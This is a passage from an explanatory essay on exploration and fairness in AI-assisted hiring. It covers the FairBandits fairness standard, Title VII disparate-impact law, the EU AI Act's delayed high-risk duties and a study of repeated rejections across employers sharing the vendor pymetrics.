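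These principles come from the Belmont Report, a 1979 framework for research on human subjects, written after outrage over the Tuskegee syphilis study. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that social media and generative AI now experiment on people constantly, without institutional checks to prevent harm.

Applying the principles to hiring is not straightforward. An employer can respect applicants' autonomy by telling them that it fills some openings partly by chance, but their consent means little if the only way to refuse is not to apply. Minimising risk is easier, because the employer can explore more when hiring cashiers than when hiring doctors, and can stop once the evidence is clear. How fairly the risk is distributed depends on the method. A coin toss exposes every applicant to the same chance, while an allowance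 for uncertainty concentrates the trials on groups the model has little data on. In hiring, those groups get more jobs as a result, but in resettlement they bear more of the risk.

The greedy alternative to exploration also puts people at risk. A model that hires only from A turns away good applicants from B, and nobody learns anything from it. This is a good reason not to treat a lack of exploration as the safe default. But deliberate exploration still requires deciding who should bear its risks, and it makes someone responsible for that decision.

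### Where standards of fairness disagree

The most familiar standard is equal shares, under which each group gets the same proportion of the jobs. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) point out in *Fairness in Learning* that this standard can conflict with accurate choices when groups really differ, and that it doesn't prevent discrimination against individuals. They propose instead that an algorithm should never favour a worse option over a better one, even while it is still learning which is which.

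Write $p_i(t)$ for the probability that the algorithm chooses option i in round t, given what it has seen, and $\mu_i$ for the option's true average reward. The algorithm is fair in their sense if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds in every round and for every pair of options:

$$p_i(t) > p_j(t) \quad \text{only if} \quad \mu_i > \mu_j.$$

Someone who already knew the averages could satisfy this at no cost by always choosing the best option. A learner doesn't know them, so it has to give two options equal chances until the evidence separates them. The algorithm that Joseph and colleagues propose, FairBandits, puts a confidence interval around each option's observed average. With $n_i$ trials of option i by round t, the interval extends on either side by about

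$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(\pi^2 (t+1)^2 / 3\delta\big)}{2 n_i}}.$$

While the intervals for two groups overlap, the algorithm tosses a coin between them. Once they separate, it drops the worse group for good.

In the example with A and B, if δ is 5%, each interval extends 0.54 either side of its average after 40 rounds with 20 hires from each group. Intervals that wide around 0.9 and 0.6 overlap heavily, and separating them would take about 390 hires from each group. FairBandits would therefore choose between A and B by coin toss throughout almost any run of 40 rounds, producing about 10 failures, compared with 4 for always hiring from A.

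If the groups were equally good, the coin-tossing rule would keep tossing the coin indefinitely with at least 95% probability, so it is an effective safeguard against acting on a learned bias. But if A really is better, B would get no more jobs after roughly 780 rounds, while equal shares would still give B half.

The delay grows quickly with the number of groups. If the intervals for A and B overlap, and so do those for B and C, the algorithm has to treat all three alike, even when A is clearly better than C. Joseph and colleagues prove that in some problems, any algorithm that meets their standard keeps losing a constant amount per round for on the order of k³ rounds, where k is the number of options. Ordinary algorithms start to improve after on the order of k rounds. Going from two groups to four would multiply the k³ delay by about eight.

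Their standard also rules out several remedies for learned bias. In some rounds, UCB1 is certain to choose a neglected option, even though that option may be worse, and a model that maximises its points under the mayor's bonus does the same. An ε-greedy learner also fails the standard, because it favours whichever option is currently ahead, even when the evidence is weak.

So far, this comparison has treated each group as a single option, which is unfair to people who differ from their group's average. Suppose two-thirds of B's applicants have a qualification and succeed 90% of the time, while the others never succeed. B's average is still 60%. Every applicant from A has the qualification and succeeds 90% of the time.

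| Rule | Jobs for B, out of 40 | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Always hire from the group with the higher average | 0 | 4 |
| Equal shares, ignoring the qualification | 20 | 10 |
| Equal shares, hiring only qualified people | 20 | 4 |
| Equal chances for equally qualified people | 13.3 | 4 |

Always hiring from A never favours the worse group, but it turns away about 27 people from B who were as good as the person hired. An employer that hires only qualified people can give B half the jobs without extra failures, but it must then choose B in three quarters of the rounds in which the two applicants are equally good. Tossing a coin in those rounds treats the individuals equally but leaves B with a third of the jobs. Tossing a coin in every round, regardless of qualifications, gives the groups equal shares and equally good applicants equal chances, but it leads to 10 failures. An employer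 that hires only qualified people has to choose between equal shares and equal chances because fewer of B's applicants are qualified.

Joseph and colleagues prefer to judge individuals by their own expected success. They accept that a group may get less overall, provided the algorithm never disfavours a member who is at least as good as the other candidates. They also discuss a related principle from Dwork and colleagues, which requires treating similar individuals similarly. That principle needs someone to define similarity, whereas Joseph and colleagues use expected success, which the algorithm has to learn.

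If an applicant's chance of success is a weighted sum of their details, a fair algorithm can learn the weights in a manageable number of rounds. But if success requires every item on an unknown list of conditions, such as a degree, a licence and a clean driving record, the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of possible conditions. The last rule in the table is therefore realistic mainly for an employer that already knows which qualifications matter.

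### The law on group-based bonuses

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US federal law on employment discrimination, forbids employers to treat applicants differently because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It can also apply to neutral practices that have much worse results for one group, which lawyers call disparate impact. Regulators use the "four-fifths rule" to identify such practices. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rule flags a job if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most-selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant.

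With 40 applicants from each group and 40 jobs, this test would flag any run in which B got 15 jobs or fewer. For B to get 16 jobs on average through coin tosses, the exploration rate must be 80%, which leads to an average of 8.8 failures if the success rates are 90% for A and 60% for B. A flagged result can prompt an investigation, but it doesn't prove that the employer broke the law.

An employer whose model has a learned bias may therefore face a claim based on the model's results. If the employer corrects the bias with a bonus that depends on group membership, it may face a claim that it treats people differently because of their group. The mayor's bonus can assign different values to two applicants with identical records only because one comes from a village with fewer previous hires. Since 1991, Title VII has also barred employers from adjusting the results of employment tests by race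 or sex, and adding points to a model's assessment looks similar.

Title VII protects individuals, so it is a weak defence to argue that the bonus is neutral over time because any group can receive it and no group keeps it permanently. A Tufa applicant who loses a job in round 12 because of the bonus gains nothing when another Tufa applicant benefits in round 30.

The stronger reply is that exploration doesn't need to refer to groups. An employer could base the exploration bonus on how little it knows about applicants with a particular kind of experience or training. Suppose it has hired two people from a new apprenticeship scheme and 50 from universities. UCB1's bonus would be 1.99 for apprentices and 0.40 for graduates, whatever their race or sex. The employer would have a business reason for the difference, since it needs to learn whether the scheme produces good workers.

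This version is easier to defend legally but less effective against learned bias. If apprentices and graduates are equally common in A and B, the allowance doesn't help B in particular, and a model that favours A can fill the extra trials with apprentices from A. If most apprentices come from B, the allowance does help B, but critics may then call it a proxy for group membership. In the hiring game, the uncertainty can only be based on the village, because the model knows nothing else about an applicant.

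*Ethical Bandits* (2017) proposes another option, "stochastic blinding", which obscures sensitive information about users, such as group membership, while the algorithm learns. The paper tests this on data from a randomised trial at Yahoo and compares the effects on users, the firm and a measure of ethical regret. The data concern clicks, so they provide little evidence about the downsides of blinding in hiring.

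It is uncertain how courts would treat any of these designs, and the law on disparate impact is changing. In 2025, President Trump called that form of liability into question in Executive Order 14281. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the order's effect on employment discrimination policy was still unclear. If disparate impact became harder to enforce, employers would have less legal reason to correct a learned bias, while the ban on treating people differently by group would still limit how they could correct it.

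The European Union's AI Act instead classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, under Annex III, which places duties on the companies that supply and use them. Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

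The legality of a group-based bonus depends mainly on EU and national equality law, so complying with the Act would not by itself make the bonus lawful.

### One bias across many employers

The harm from a learned bias also depends on how many employers share it. Suppose ten employers each use a greedy model, the two groups are equally good, and each model settles on one group at random. The chance that all ten models favour A, shutting out everyone in B, is 1 in 1,024. If the models share one record of past hires, they all settle on the same group, and that chance rises to 1 in 2, even though each group still gets half the jobs on average.

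The biases may not cancel out even with separate records, since Claude Sonnet 4 made similar choices from run to run in the hiring game. If employers use the same model and list the groups in the same order, a habit such as starting with the first option could lead many of them to favour the same group. Inherited biases are even more likely to repeat, because they are already in the model that every employer uses.

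A shared record also reduces how much each employer has to explore. FairBandits took about 780 rounds to distinguish success rates of 90% and 60%. A hundred employers with 40 openings each could together reach that number after about eight openings apiece. The trials would cause about 1.2 extra failures per employer, compared with six if each employer chose between the groups by coin toss for all 40 openings. This assumes that the groups differ in the same way at every employer. With enough exploration, a shared record could therefore correct an error sooner, although it spreads the error when the models explore too little.

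Bommasani and colleagues analysed real data from 4.2 million applications, which 3.4 million people submitted to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used the same vendor, pymetrics, which has applicants play online games that measure traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to recognise people whose play resembled that of at least 50 current employees in the role. On average, the models recommended 58% of applicants per position.

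Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But 10.6% of individual positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and 15%. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains that a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs can look fair on average.

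The study also found that some people were rejected everywhere they applied. No position recommended 10% of those who applied to four positions or 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the overall average, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The observed rates were also significantly higher than the researchers' more careful baseline, which used each position's actual rejection rate. Some employers used the same model, but few people applied to two of them, so most of the overlap in rejections came from different models evaluating the same stored game results.

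It is harder to say how much of this the shared vendor caused. Some applicants may be weaker candidates for most of these jobs, in which case employers deciding separately would also tend to reject them. The researchers had no independent measure of applicant quality. For comparison, they used an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American firms, where rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. But that experiment used equally appealing résumés, which removed most of the differences in quality that could lead separate firms to agree. The comparison therefore probably overstates the vendor's effect.

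In a simulation, the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But people had to apply widely to benefit. Those who kept to jobs related to the ones they had actually applied for needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

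None of this is direct evidence of learned bias. The models were classifiers trained on current employees' game results, not language models that learned from the outcomes of their own recommendations. The data cover only one vendor and do not include final hiring decisions. Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* reports that the researchers do not yet know what caused the racial disparities, which appeared even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. The study does show that applicants can face repeated rejections when employers share a vendor, and that pooled figures can hide disparities in individual jobs.

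Auditors can miss such disparities if they combine too much data. New York City's Local Law 144 regulates automated hiring tools. Its guidance allows a vendor to give an auditor historical data from several employers, and the sample calculation appears to merge all of it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring adverse impact for each position instead. For a model that learns from its own choices, auditors would also need to separate the results by the record of past hires it learned from, since the same model could develop opposite biases at two employers filling the same kind of job.
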